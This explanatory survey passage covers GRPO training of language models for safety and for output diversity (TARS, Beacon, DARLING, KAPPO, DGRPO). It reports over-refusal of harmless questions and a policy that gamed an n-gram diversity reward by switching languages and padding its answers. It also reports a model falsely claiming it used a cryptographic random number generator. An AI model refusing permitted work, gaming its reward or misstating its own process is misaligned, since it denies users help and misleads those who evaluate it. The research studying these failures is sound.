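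An entropy bonus, which some trainers add to encourage varied output, can make uniform groups harmful. The advantages in these groups are zero, so only the bonus and the KL penalty act on the policy. Chen and colleagues show that the best policy among the unsafe responses is then proportional to π_ref(y | x)^α, where α is the KL coefficient divided by the sum of the KL and entropy coefficients. If the two coefficients are equal, α is 0.5, and a response that was nine times as likely as another under π_ref becomes only three times as likely, which makes the policy's unsafe responses more varied. Chen and colleagues observed this during training, when unsafe responses to difficult prompts stayed common and covered a wider range of meanings.

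The same problem occurs with needless refusals. If a policy refuses a harmless question every time, none of its sampled groups contain an answer that could be rewarded over a refusal, so GRPO alone can't easily undo the habit.

### Mixing harmful and harmless prompts

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) built TARS, a training recipe that gives the policy incentives both to refuse and to answer. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and briefly trained it to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about harmful requests. They then ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts with eight responses each. For harmful prompts, a moderation service rated the answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. The reward was 1 if the highest rating was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that rating. For harmless prompts, a general preference model scored the answer, and the logistic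 function converted the score to a reward between 0 and 1. A response without properly marked reasoning received a reward of 0.

Kim and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.1 to leave the policy more freedom to explore. The threshold also avoids the problem with the egg prompt, because safe answers all score 1. But this also means that a blank reply scores as high as a thoughtful one.

That weakness appeared when they trained only on harmful prompts. The reward soon reached its maximum, responses became very short, and the policy began to refuse harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts prevented this collapse, because refusing a harmless prompt scores worse than answering it well. Adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous further reduced needless refusals without making the policy less safe.

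Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the policy safer but more likely to refuse harmless questions, and it shortened the reasoning. They measured safety on HarmBench under four kinds of attack and needless refusals on XSTest, using judges that had not supplied the training rewards. TARS balanced safety against needless refusals better than supervised training or DPO on the same prompts, and better than reinforcement learning without reasoning. One of the attacks, PAIR, uses another language model to reword a request repeatedly until the policy complies. With equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts, TARS resisted PAIR in 94% of cases and supervised training in 73%. These figures count only responses that kept the reasoning format, as nearly all did.

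Splitting the reward by prompt type mattered less than mixing the prompts. Using the preference model for harmful prompts as well gave a similar balance between safety and refusals, but a narrower range of possible balances. Longer imitation training before GRPO also narrowed the range. Kim and colleagues attribute this to less varied responses, which is consistent with GRPO's need for groups that contain both outcomes.

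### Plain GRPO and a modified version on reasoning models

Chen and colleagues tested larger reasoning models, including two that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Their method, Beacon, changes GRPO in four ways:

- It discards the quarter of responses with the least contrast in their advantages.
- On harmful prompts, it also trains the policy to imitate a safe reference response, which gives a direction even when every sampled response is unsafe.
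- It rewards only safety on harmful prompts. On harmless ones, the reward is the safety score or the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, whichever is lower.
- It applies an additional KL penalty on harmless prompts only.

ArmoRM supplies the scores. On a harmless prompt, a refusal that scores 0.95 for safety, 0.10 for usefulness and 0.60 for honesty gets an overall score of 0.55, while an answer that scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 gets 0.80. The refusal's high safety score therefore does not make up for its low usefulness.

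The next table averages the harmful-answer rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and gives needless refusals on XSTest separately.

| Policy | Harmful: before | Harmful: GRPO | Harmful: Beacon | Refusals: before | Refusals: GRPO | Refusals: Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 33.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 20.0% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
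| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% | 30.8% | 21.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% | 13.0% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

Plain GRPO made the distilled models much safer, but the 8-billion-parameter one refused a quarter of the harmless questions. GRPO helped Qwen3-8B only moderately. Qwen3-4B improved on two of the safety benchmarks, but its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 8% to 32%. Beacon had the lowest average rate of harmful answers in every case and almost no needless refusals.

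The safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 judged the harmful answers. It had also filtered the reference responses that Beacon imitates, which could have favored Beacon. But human annotators and GPT-6 gave similar results for Qwen3-8B, so the improvement does not depend on that classifier.

It is less clear which change was responsible. Chen and colleagues summarize safety by averaging the three harmful-answer rates with the XSTest refusal rate. For Qwen3-8B, this average was 15.5% with GRPO, 5.2% when the only change was discarding low-contrast responses, and 1.9% with all four changes. The discarded quarter of responses contribute least to the update, so removing them should not have such a large effect. The first two runs may have differed in other ways. With every change except the reference responses, the average was 4.7%, so imitating safe reference responses helped, but most of the improvement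 over plain GRPO did not require it. GDPO, which standardizes each reward separately, did no better than GRPO, at 16.1%.

Supervised training remains a strong competitor to GRPO and takes less compute. Lee and colleagues tell a model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, keep the responses that Llama-Guard-3 accepts, and then train the model to give such responses without the hint. The hint produces refusals to prompts that the model would rarely refuse in ordinary sampling. On Qwen3-0.6B, the method was safer than GRPO after about a seventh of the training time. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave 5.6% harmful answers after training with this method and 20.0% after plain GRPO. On the distilled 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO led to fewer harmful answers (13.0% against 24.9%) but more needless refusals (25.6% against 1.6%).

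## Why responses to the same prompt become alike

GRPO learns only from differences between responses in a group, but training with it makes those responses more alike, which is called diversity collapse. This matters most on open-ended prompts, where many different answers are good and a user who asks twice usually wants a different idea the second time.

An ordinary reward does not penalize responses for being alike. The reward model scores each response separately from the rest of its group, so a tenth copy of the best answer scores as high as the first. The policy gets the highest average score by always writing the top-scoring answer, even if that answer scores only slightly higher than the next.

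### Three equally good answers

Suppose a prompt has three equally good answers, A, B and C, and the policy writes each a third of the time. The reward model scores A at 5.1 and the other two at 5.0, which implies a 52.5% chance that a person would prefer A to B, or A to C. The table shows how A's probability changes with groups of eight responses and a simple update rule. Each update multiplies an answer's probability by e^(0.1 × its average advantage) and then rescales the three probabilities to sum to one.

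| Updates | A's probability, dividing by the group's standard deviation | A's probability, without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 35% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 98% |

A takes over with or without the division, but about 24 times faster with it. Shrinking the gap to 0.01 would leave the middle column unchanged and make the takeover in the last column ten times slower. The division also speeds up the final stage. When seven responses in a group are A and one is B, B's advantage is −2.65, so GRPO discourages an alternative most strongly when it has become rare.

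### What the KL penalty can preserve

Without the division, the KL penalty stops A's rise at a point that depends on β. In the standard objective, a score gap multiplies A's odds against B by e^(gap/β), so A would end at 38% with a β of 0.5, at 86% with 0.04, and at practically 100% with 0.001. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this exponential relationship that collapse is often the correct solution to the objective, not a failure of the optimizer. GRPO's division cancels the size of the gap, and A ends near 100% even at a β of 0.04.

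*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer that the reference policy can write keeps a nonzero probability. But that probability can be too small to be useful. With a β of 0.001, A would be e^100 times as likely as B, and nobody would ever sample B.

The penalty preserves the ratio between the probabilities of answers with equal scores. B and C stay equally likely in the example because they started that way. If the reference policy wrote B nine times as often as C, the optimal policy would too, whatever the value of β. The penalty can therefore preserve the reference policy's variety, but it also preserves that policy's imbalances. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case, where a minority opinion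 is almost erased, as can happen when the reference policy favors one answer by 99 to 1. The paper finds that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence, the broad family of measures to which it belongs, does not help.

### A theory of how variety decays

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, describe training with an equation from population biology, in which responses compete for probability as types compete for a share of a population. For any two responses i and j,

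rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = (φ_i − φ_j) − ε · log(p_i / p_j)

Here φ is the score that the algorithm effectively assigns to a response, and ε is the weight of an entropy bonus. The difference in scores moves the two probabilities apart, while the bonus moves them closer together. The update rule in the three-answer example is a step-by-step version of this equation with ε = 0.

The theory predicts a different kind of decay for each of three algorithms when two answers are both correct:

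- **STaR**, which retrains a model on its own correct solutions, gives the more common answer the higher effective score. A small initial lead grows until one answer has nearly all the probability.
- **GRPO** gives both answers the same effective score, so their ratio has no systematic tendency to change. Sampling luck still moves it. If a group happens to contain five copies of one correct answer, two of the other and one mistake, the first answer gets more reinforcement. No force restores the balance, and over many updates the policy can drift to a single answer.
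- **DPO** pushes the two probabilities toward equality, although this may only equalize different wordings of one idea.

The GRPO result assumes a verifier, which gives all correct answers the same reward. A reward model almost never scores two correct answers equally. The small differences in score make φ_i − φ_j nonzero, so instead of slow random drift, the higher-scoring answers steadily take over, as in the table.

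An entropy bonus can stop one response from taking over. If the difference between two responses' scores is constant, the log-ratio of their probabilities settles at that difference divided by ε, the weight of the bonus. But the bonus also raises the probability of bad answers. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, each wrong answer is e^(−1/ε) times as likely as a correct one, or 14% as likely when ε is 0.5, and there are usually far more wrong answers than correct ones. Entropy also counts a reworded answer as a new one, so Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose adding a penalty for similarity in meaning.

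Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a bleaker result for equally good answers. They model ordinary gradient steps on the network's outputs, for which

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where a is the advantage before any scaling. Suppose two good answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a bad one has 20%. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, both good answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the terms are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common answer pulls ahead. The pressure fades as the bad answer disappears, because the good answers' advantages then approach zero. The two theories differ because they assume different update rules. A real language model shares its parameters across all answers and follows neither rule exactly.

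### Counting distinct answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, measured variety using 1,100 prompts that different people should answer differently. They wrote 100 of the prompts and took the rest from WildChat. A model answers each prompt ten times, and a classifier groups equivalent answers. Two answers are equivalent if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other, as with two stories that have the same plot but different character names. The score is the number of distinct answers, from 1 to 10. The classifier matched human labels on 79% of held-out pairs (the paper's appendix gives 71%), so small differences in the score mean little.

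GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five published answers to a question about the best car to buy in 2023, while eight people named eight different cars. Showing three leading models their earlier answers and asking for something different raised their variety to about the human level, so the models could still produce the alternatives but seldom sampled them.

Giving more distinct answers does not necessarily make a model better. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers of the 20 models tested, averaging 6.74, but Gemma 2 27B, which averaged 3.03, scored higher on a measure that combines variety with quality.

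Li and colleagues used this count in the Meta experiment, where GRPO trained Llama policies on the scores of a single reward model.

| Policy | Distinct answers before | Distinct answers after GRPO | Distinct four-word sequences before | Distinct four-word sequences after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.28 | 2.08 | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2.95 | 2.31 | 91.7% | 94.6% |

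The smaller policy lost 61% of its distinct answers and the larger one lost 22%. The larger policy had fewer distinct answers to begin with. For example, when asked where to shop for a leather wallet, it answered "Amazon" four times out of four before this training began. Variety of wording hardly changed in either policy, so a developer who tracks only repeated phrases would miss the loss of distinct answers.

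Leaving out the division by the standard deviation preserved little of the smaller policy's variety. The three-answer example suggests why. Without the division, the favored answer still comes to dominate, but after more updates, and the roughly 3,000 updates in this training may have been enough for that to happen.

### Variety lost before reinforcement learning

A low count of distinct responses can have three causes. The starting model may already have lost its variety, the reward model may give high scores to only a narrow range of responses, or the optimizer may concentrate probability on a few responses regardless of which kinds the reward model scores highly.

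In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) isolate how much the starting model contributes to the similarity between responses. They studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a checkpoint after every training stage. For 15 tasks, they sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

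| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before reinforcement learning. The Think version lost the most variety in supervised training, probably because its examples came from only two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the less varied Think model and recovered some variety by training on examples from more sources.

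Reinforcement learning with a learned reward could still reduce variety despite these figures, because Olmo's final stage used a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards, which didn't favor any one kind of story. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in creative writing, but a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. On GSM8K, where the reward did apply, the Instruct version's reinforcement learning removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's.

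Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, just 38% of the decline remained on one set of programming problems. On tasks that required following exact instructions, 83% remained, so there the models had mostly lost good alternatives.

### The reward model's taste and the optimizer's sharpening

In the Meta experiment, the smaller policy's count fell during GRPO itself, so the starting model cannot account for that drop. The reward model or the optimizer could still have caused it.

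Reward models favor a narrow range of responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared responses that differed in one feature and found that preference models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models favor the style of particular language models, though this explained only about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average. Some of this narrowness comes from annotators, who, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), systematically prefer familiar, typical text to novel alternatives.

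The reward model's preferences help determine which answer comes to dominate. For example, the policy trained on one reward model put "galactic" in nearly every story. Retraining the counseling reward model produced different habits, which suggests that the habits came from the reward model. But neither experiment counted distinct answers, so they don't show how much variety changing the reward model would preserve.

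Training with random rewards isolates the optimizer's effect, because random rewards don't favor any response. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO's clipping can still narrow the policy under these rewards. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% stops gaining at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%, so the upper clip holds back only rare tokens. The lower clip has the opposite effect on entropy, because it keeps rare tokens from falling further. Without clipping, the average first-order effect of random rewards on entropy is zero. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that unclipped random rewards can raise entropy if the policy starts heavily skewed.

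Clipping matters only if the trainer takes several gradient steps on one batch. Park and colleagues measured variety token by token, mainly in mathematics, which is quite different from counting ideas in stories. Their result shows that the optimizer can reduce variety by itself, but not that clipping caused the loss of variety in the Meta experiment.

In the Meta experiment, Li and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter policy with the same reward model but increased the reward for responses that the policy was unlikely to write. The policy then gave 3.53 distinct answers, compared with 2.08 after ordinary GRPO. Both runs used the same reward model, so its preferences did not make the whole loss unavoidable. Measuring how much of the loss those preferences caused would require training one starting model with several reward models, keeping every other setting fixed, and counting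 distinct answers after each run.

### Controlling sharpening

In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) define sharpening as concentrating probability on solutions the model already finds easily. They detect it by giving the model k attempts per problem. Sharpening raises the success rate for one attempt, but the gain shrinks as k grows because the starting model also finds those solutions given enough attempts.

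Their remedy, KAPPO, trains for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They prove that with a KL penalty, a trainer can reach the same optimal policy with ordinary one-attempt training by multiplying each prompt's reward by

k · (1 − p*)^(k − 1)

where p* is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. With k at 4, the multiplier is 0.004 for a problem that this policy solves 90% of the time and 2.9 for one that it solves 10% of the time. Training therefore nearly stops on easy problems and concentrates on hard ones. The trainer estimates the multipliers once, from samples of the reference policy, which adds at most 5% to the training time.

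The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and an Olmo model on mathematics problems and tested them on the 2026 AIME. Training with k above 1 usually reduced single-attempt accuracy somewhat but helped the models solve more problems when they had many attempts. The same pattern appeared on programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed. KAPPO matched PKPO while generating only one new response per prompt at each update, whereas PKPO needs at least k.

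None of these experiments used a reward model, but the theory also covers graded scores, where the objective is the best score among k responses. Applying its formula to the three answers with k = 4 would put A at 55% instead of 86% when β is 0.04, and at 82% instead of nearly 100% when β is 0.001. Training favors A less as A becomes common, because four attempts then almost always include it.

GRPO's division would undo this benefit. The three answers have only two distinct scores, so the division cancels any change in the gap between them. Matrenok and colleagues kept the division in their version of GRPO, where the transformation could still change the spacing among several levels of test results.

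KAPPO's objective also doesn't reward variety. A policy that writes the same excellent story four times gets the same maximum score as one that writes four different excellent stories. KAPPO can therefore slow the loss of variety, but a policy that has already settled on one story gets no extra reward for writing others.

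## Rewarding responses for differing from their group

An ordinary reward model does not reward a policy for variety, but group-relative training makes it easy to do so. The trainer already samples several responses to each prompt, so it can add a diversity reward for responses that differ from the others in their group. The results depend heavily on how the trainer measures difference and combines the diversity reward with the quality reward.

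### How DARLING scores a group

In the Meta experiment, Li and colleagues developed DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), which uses a small classifier to detect whether two responses say essentially the same thing. NoveltyBench already had such a classifier, but it could handle only 512 tokens, so the researchers trained a new one that handles up to 8,192, using 1,000 pairs that people had labeled for the benchmark. The new classifier matched the human labels on 78% of 100 held-out pairs, about as often as the original, and did better than GPT-4o.

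A response's diversity score is the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it:

d_i = (number of other responses that differ from response i) / (G − 1)

DARLING multiplies the reward model's score by d_i, then subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the prompt asks for a joke about programming. Jokes A and B both play on the two meanings of "bug", while C and D each use a different idea.

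| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Diversity score | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Advantage from the score alone | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Advantage with DARLING | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

C now gets the strongest reinforcement, although its score is slightly lower than B's. D is just as different from the rest, but it is a weak joke and training still discourages it.

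This reward can keep several answers in use, because an answer's reward falls as it becomes more common. In the earlier example with three answers scoring 5.1, 5.0 and 5.0, GRPO raised the probability of the first to nearly 100%. With DARLING and a perfect classifier, the policy would settle at about 34% for the first answer and 33% for each of the others, even without a KL penalty. But DARLING cannot restore variety that has completely disappeared. If all the responses in a group are copies of one another, every diversity score is zero and so is every advantage.

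### Multiplying a score that has no fixed zero

With DARLING, adding the same constant to all four jokes' scores changes the advantages considerably. It should make no difference, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero.

| Constant added to every score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −0.8 | −1.2 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| −6 | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

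If 6 points are added to every score, DARLING reinforces the weak joke D and discourages A, the best of the four. Subtracting 6 points instead makes all the scores negative, and because multiplying a negative score by 2/3 raises it, the method then favors the repeated pun.

A developer can avoid this by first converting the scores to positive numbers, as the GR3 length correction does, or by adding the diversity score instead of multiplying by it. Li and colleagues tried addition with the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, after standardizing quality and diversity so that neither would dominate. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval was 53.2% with addition and 55.2% with multiplication. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, it was 69.2% with addition and 68.8% with multiplication. On NoveltyBench, the policy gave 5.23 distinct answers with addition and 5.49 with multiplication. Li and colleagues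 chose multiplication because it doesn't require setting a weight or matching the two scales. Addition is safer with a reward model that often gives negative scores, because subtracting the group's mean then removes any constant offset in those scores.

### Results on chat and creative writing

The next table compares DARLING with GRPO trained on quality alone. The EQ-Bench ratings work like chess ratings and come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's comparisons of stories.

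| Policy | Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | EQ-Bench rating | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B | None | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B | GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

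Both DARLING policies gave more distinct answers than before training, and both had higher win rates than the GRPO policies. However, besides rewarding responses for differing from their group, DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues separated the two changes for the smaller policy.

| Reward | Division by the standard deviation | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
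|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Omitting the division accounts for 3.8 of DARLING's 6.4-point lead on AlpacaEval and for nearly all of its lead on Arena-Hard. The diversity reward therefore added little to these win rates once the division was removed, but it produced nearly all the gain in variety.

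The diversity reward also worked much better without the division, which cut the number of distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35. A likely reason is that the division gives too much weight to groups that are already varied. Suppose four different answers score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. Without the division, their advantages are at most ±0.015. In another group, two copies and two different answers all score 3, so the products are 2, 2, 3 and 3 and the advantages are ±0.5. The second group then affects the policy far more, making the different answers more likely and the copies less likely. With the division, the advantages are up to ±1.34 in the first group and ±1 in the second, so training reinforces a slightly higher score in the first group about as strongly as it reinforces variety in the second.

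### Rewards for unusual wording

Li and colleagues also tried a simpler measure that needs no classifier, the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. On chat prompts, the resulting policy did about as well as DARLING on quality but gave only 3.59 distinct answers, because it had learned to vary the wording of its responses more than their content.

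On mathematics, the policy exploited this reward by switching to another language or continuing to write after the final answer. In one example, it solved a geometry problem, then wrote about which parts had been hard, what it had learned and how difficult the problem was. The program that graded the solutions checked only the final answer, so the extra text added many word sequences that no other response contained without lowering the score for correctness.

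For the mathematics version of DARLING, the researchers trained a separate classifier to judge whether two solutions use different strategies. Llama-3.3-70B labeled the classifier's training pairs, and the classifier matched Llama's labels on 89% of 200 held-out pairs. The table shows average results on four sets of competition problems for a policy trained from Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 128 attempts |
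|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × unusual word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × different strategies | 26.9% | 61.0% |

Omitting the division had almost no effect on the mathematics results, so the diversity reward probably produced most of DARLING's gain there. A wrong answer in mathematics scores zero however unusual it is, but a policy trained with a reward model could earn reward for answers that are both unusual and wrong.

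### Favoring unlikely responses

A trainer can also use the policy's own probabilities as a measure of difference. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a language model to write mathematical proofs that the program Lean could check. They found that GRPO seldom raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs. Their method, GRPO-Unlikeliness, ranks the responses in each group from most likely (rank 1) to least likely (rank G) and multiplies the reward by

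1 − 0.25 · (G − rank) / G

In a group of four, the factors are 0.81, 0.88, 0.94 and 1, so a correct proof gets the largest reward when it is the least likely of the four. The trainer skips groups whose proofs are all correct or all wrong, so this factor is never the only source of differences in reward.

The method solved 8,023 of 9,600 training theorems, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the original model. It was slightly less accurate with one or two attempts per theorem. The method's training run also used a KL penalty five times stronger, but a control model trained with only that change solved few problems that the original model could not.

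The method was less successful with a learned reward. In the Meta experiment, it raised the smaller policy's distinct answers to 3.53 but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 48.7% to 45.6%. For the larger policy, distinct answers rose from 2.31 to 3.15 and the win rate fell from 73.3% to 69.5%. EQ-Bench ratings improved for both policies, though by less than with DARLING.

Probability is a poor measure of originality for open-ended text. A common idea in odd wording can be less likely than a new idea in plain wording. Longer responses also tend to be less likely, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If the reward model already favors length, rewarding unlikely responses could make that bias worse.

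### Distances between meanings

Other methods use an embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The distance between two lists then gives a graded measure of difference, where DARLING's classifier gives only a yes or no. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, tested a method of this kind called Diversified GRPO (DGRPO). Its reward is

r_i = σ((s_i − T) / τ) × (average distance from response i to the rest of the group)

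Here s_i is the reward model's score, T is a quality threshold and τ sets how sharply the reward rises around the threshold. The logistic function σ keeps the quality factor positive, which avoids the problem with negative scores.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 21,000 open-ended prompts, using either DGRPO or DARLING. They also trained versions with a deviation reward, which favors responses far from the untrained model's. They counted distinct answers among 64 responses to each NoveltyBench prompt, so these counts cannot be compared with the Meta experiment's. A language model rated quality from 0 to 100.

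| Training | Quality | Distinct answers out of 64 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 18.1 | 261 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 37.1 | – |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 | – |
| DGRPO with deviation reward | 77.3 | 33.4 | 23 |
| DARLING with deviation reward | 88.4 | 28.1 | 410 |

DGRPO doubled the number of distinct answers but slightly reduced quality, while DARLING improved quality but added little variety. Division by the standard deviation may explain DARLING's weak result, since removing it had made a large difference in the Meta experiment. Albalak and colleagues write that all their models used GRPO and differed only in the reward, and their GRPO formula includes the division. However, they also report using DARLING's original training settings, so it is unclear whether they applied the division to DARLING.

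The deviation reward changed the style of the responses as well as their content. DGRPO's answers shrank to an average of 23 tokens, and when asked to describe a new era as a time traveler, the policy wrote one short line. DARLING's answers grew longer, and the share containing a list rose from 43% to 86%. Larger groups gave DGRPO more responses to compare, but increasing the group from 8 to 64 responses reduced quality from 77.3 to 69.1 and distinct answers from 33.4 to 24.5.

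Albalak and colleagues argue against training the responding model for variety. Their method, creative priming, trains a second model to write a short hint for each prompt, and rewards hints that lead to good and varied responses. With Qwen3-8B it produced 39.5 distinct answers at a quality of 88.2, slightly better than DGRPO on both measures. Hints from an untrained model produced only 20.0, so most of the gain came from the training. The hints also helped models not used in the training. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 2.8 distinct answers to 28.5. The drawback is that every answer requires generating a hint first.

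### Adding diversity to pairwise rewards

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced PPR-GDE, which combines a diversity reward with a pairwise judge. The method splits each group of responses into pairs, and the judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts conflict, the trainer discards both responses. Otherwise the winner gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one. A winner longer than the shortest winner in the group gets a smaller reward.

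The diversity reward depends on how far a response's embedding lies from the average embedding of its subgroup. The method rescales these distances so that the farthest response gets 1 and the nearest gets 0. This could turn a trivial difference in distance into a reward difference of 1, so the method gives no diversity reward when the distances are nearly equal.

Cao and colleagues trained three small Qwen models to play characters in conversation. The models' responses to a prompt formed 15% to 47% more clusters of meaning with PPR-GDE than with GRPO, but all three still gave less varied responses than before training. They also stayed in character slightly better than with GRPO. The next table shows how changing one part of the method affected the 3-billion-parameter model.

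| Version | Staying in character | Answering general questions in character | Clusters of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Without the diversity reward | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| With single scores instead of comparisons | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

In the last version, the diversity reward dominated and the model often broke character. This can happen whenever a trainer adds two rewards with different spreads, so the result does not show that pairwise comparisons are essential.

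Cao and colleagues conclude that variety lowers answer quality, because removing the diversity reward raised the score for answers to general questions from 2.60 to 2.81. But the version with single scores was by far the most varied and still scored 2.72, higher than the full method, so quality does not simply fall as variety increases.

### Rewarding rare kinds of image

Image generators trained with GRPO also lose variety, for example by giving every portrait nearly the same face and camera angle. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, group the images for each prompt into clusters that look alike and add a bonus for belonging to a small cluster:

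bonus = 0.7 · √(number of images for the prompt / number of images in the cluster)

If six of eight images look alike and the other two form a second cluster, each of the six gets a bonus of 0.81 and each of the two gets 1.4. The square root keeps a single odd image from getting an extreme bonus.

Across two image generators and two reward models, images for the same prompt differed from one another by 14% to 19% more than with ordinary GRPO, and several automated quality ratings were equal or slightly higher. Part of the improvement came from a penalty for moving away from the original model. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the steps determined about two thirds of the variety, so they applied the penalty only during the early steps. The GRPO baseline had no such penalty, so the comparison overstates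 the effect of the bonus. In a separate test, adding the bonus to the penalty increased variety further.

### Does variety cost quality?

A common objection to diversity rewards is that they make a policy's responses worse. If one answer is the best, encouraging the policy to write others must lower its average score. DGRPO's falling quality and GRPO-Unlikeliness's lower win rates fit this objection. DARLING's higher win rates do not directly contradict it, because they measure quality on a benchmark, not the score used in training. A diversity reward can lower the training score while improving the responses, for example by discouraging a habit that the reward model scores too highly.

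The mathematics results are the strongest evidence that variety can improve quality. A program checked the answers, so a judge's taste could not have affected the results. DARLING solved more problems even with a single attempt at each. Li and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a policy that tries several strategies is more likely to find one that works. It is less clear that this carries over to writing, where the reward model may be wrong about which new approach is better.

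The win rates for chat and writing come from language-model judges that compare single responses, so they don't measure whether a person would prefer five varied stories to five similar ones. Judges can also reward impressive-sounding text. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original 70-billion-parameter policy chose 53 all four times. After DARLING training it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, but in three of these answers it falsely claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator. Li and colleagues show no answers from ordinary GRPO to this prompt, so the false claims may come from the reward model rather than the diversity reward.

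The count of distinct answers has a similar weakness. DARLING's classifier and NoveltyBench's scoring classifier were trained on the same human labels, so they may share errors that the policy can exploit. The earlier question about where to shop for a leather wallet may be an example. DARLING recommended the same shop in two of four answers, for different reasons. Li and colleagues count this as a meaningful difference, but a user who wanted another shop would probably disagree.

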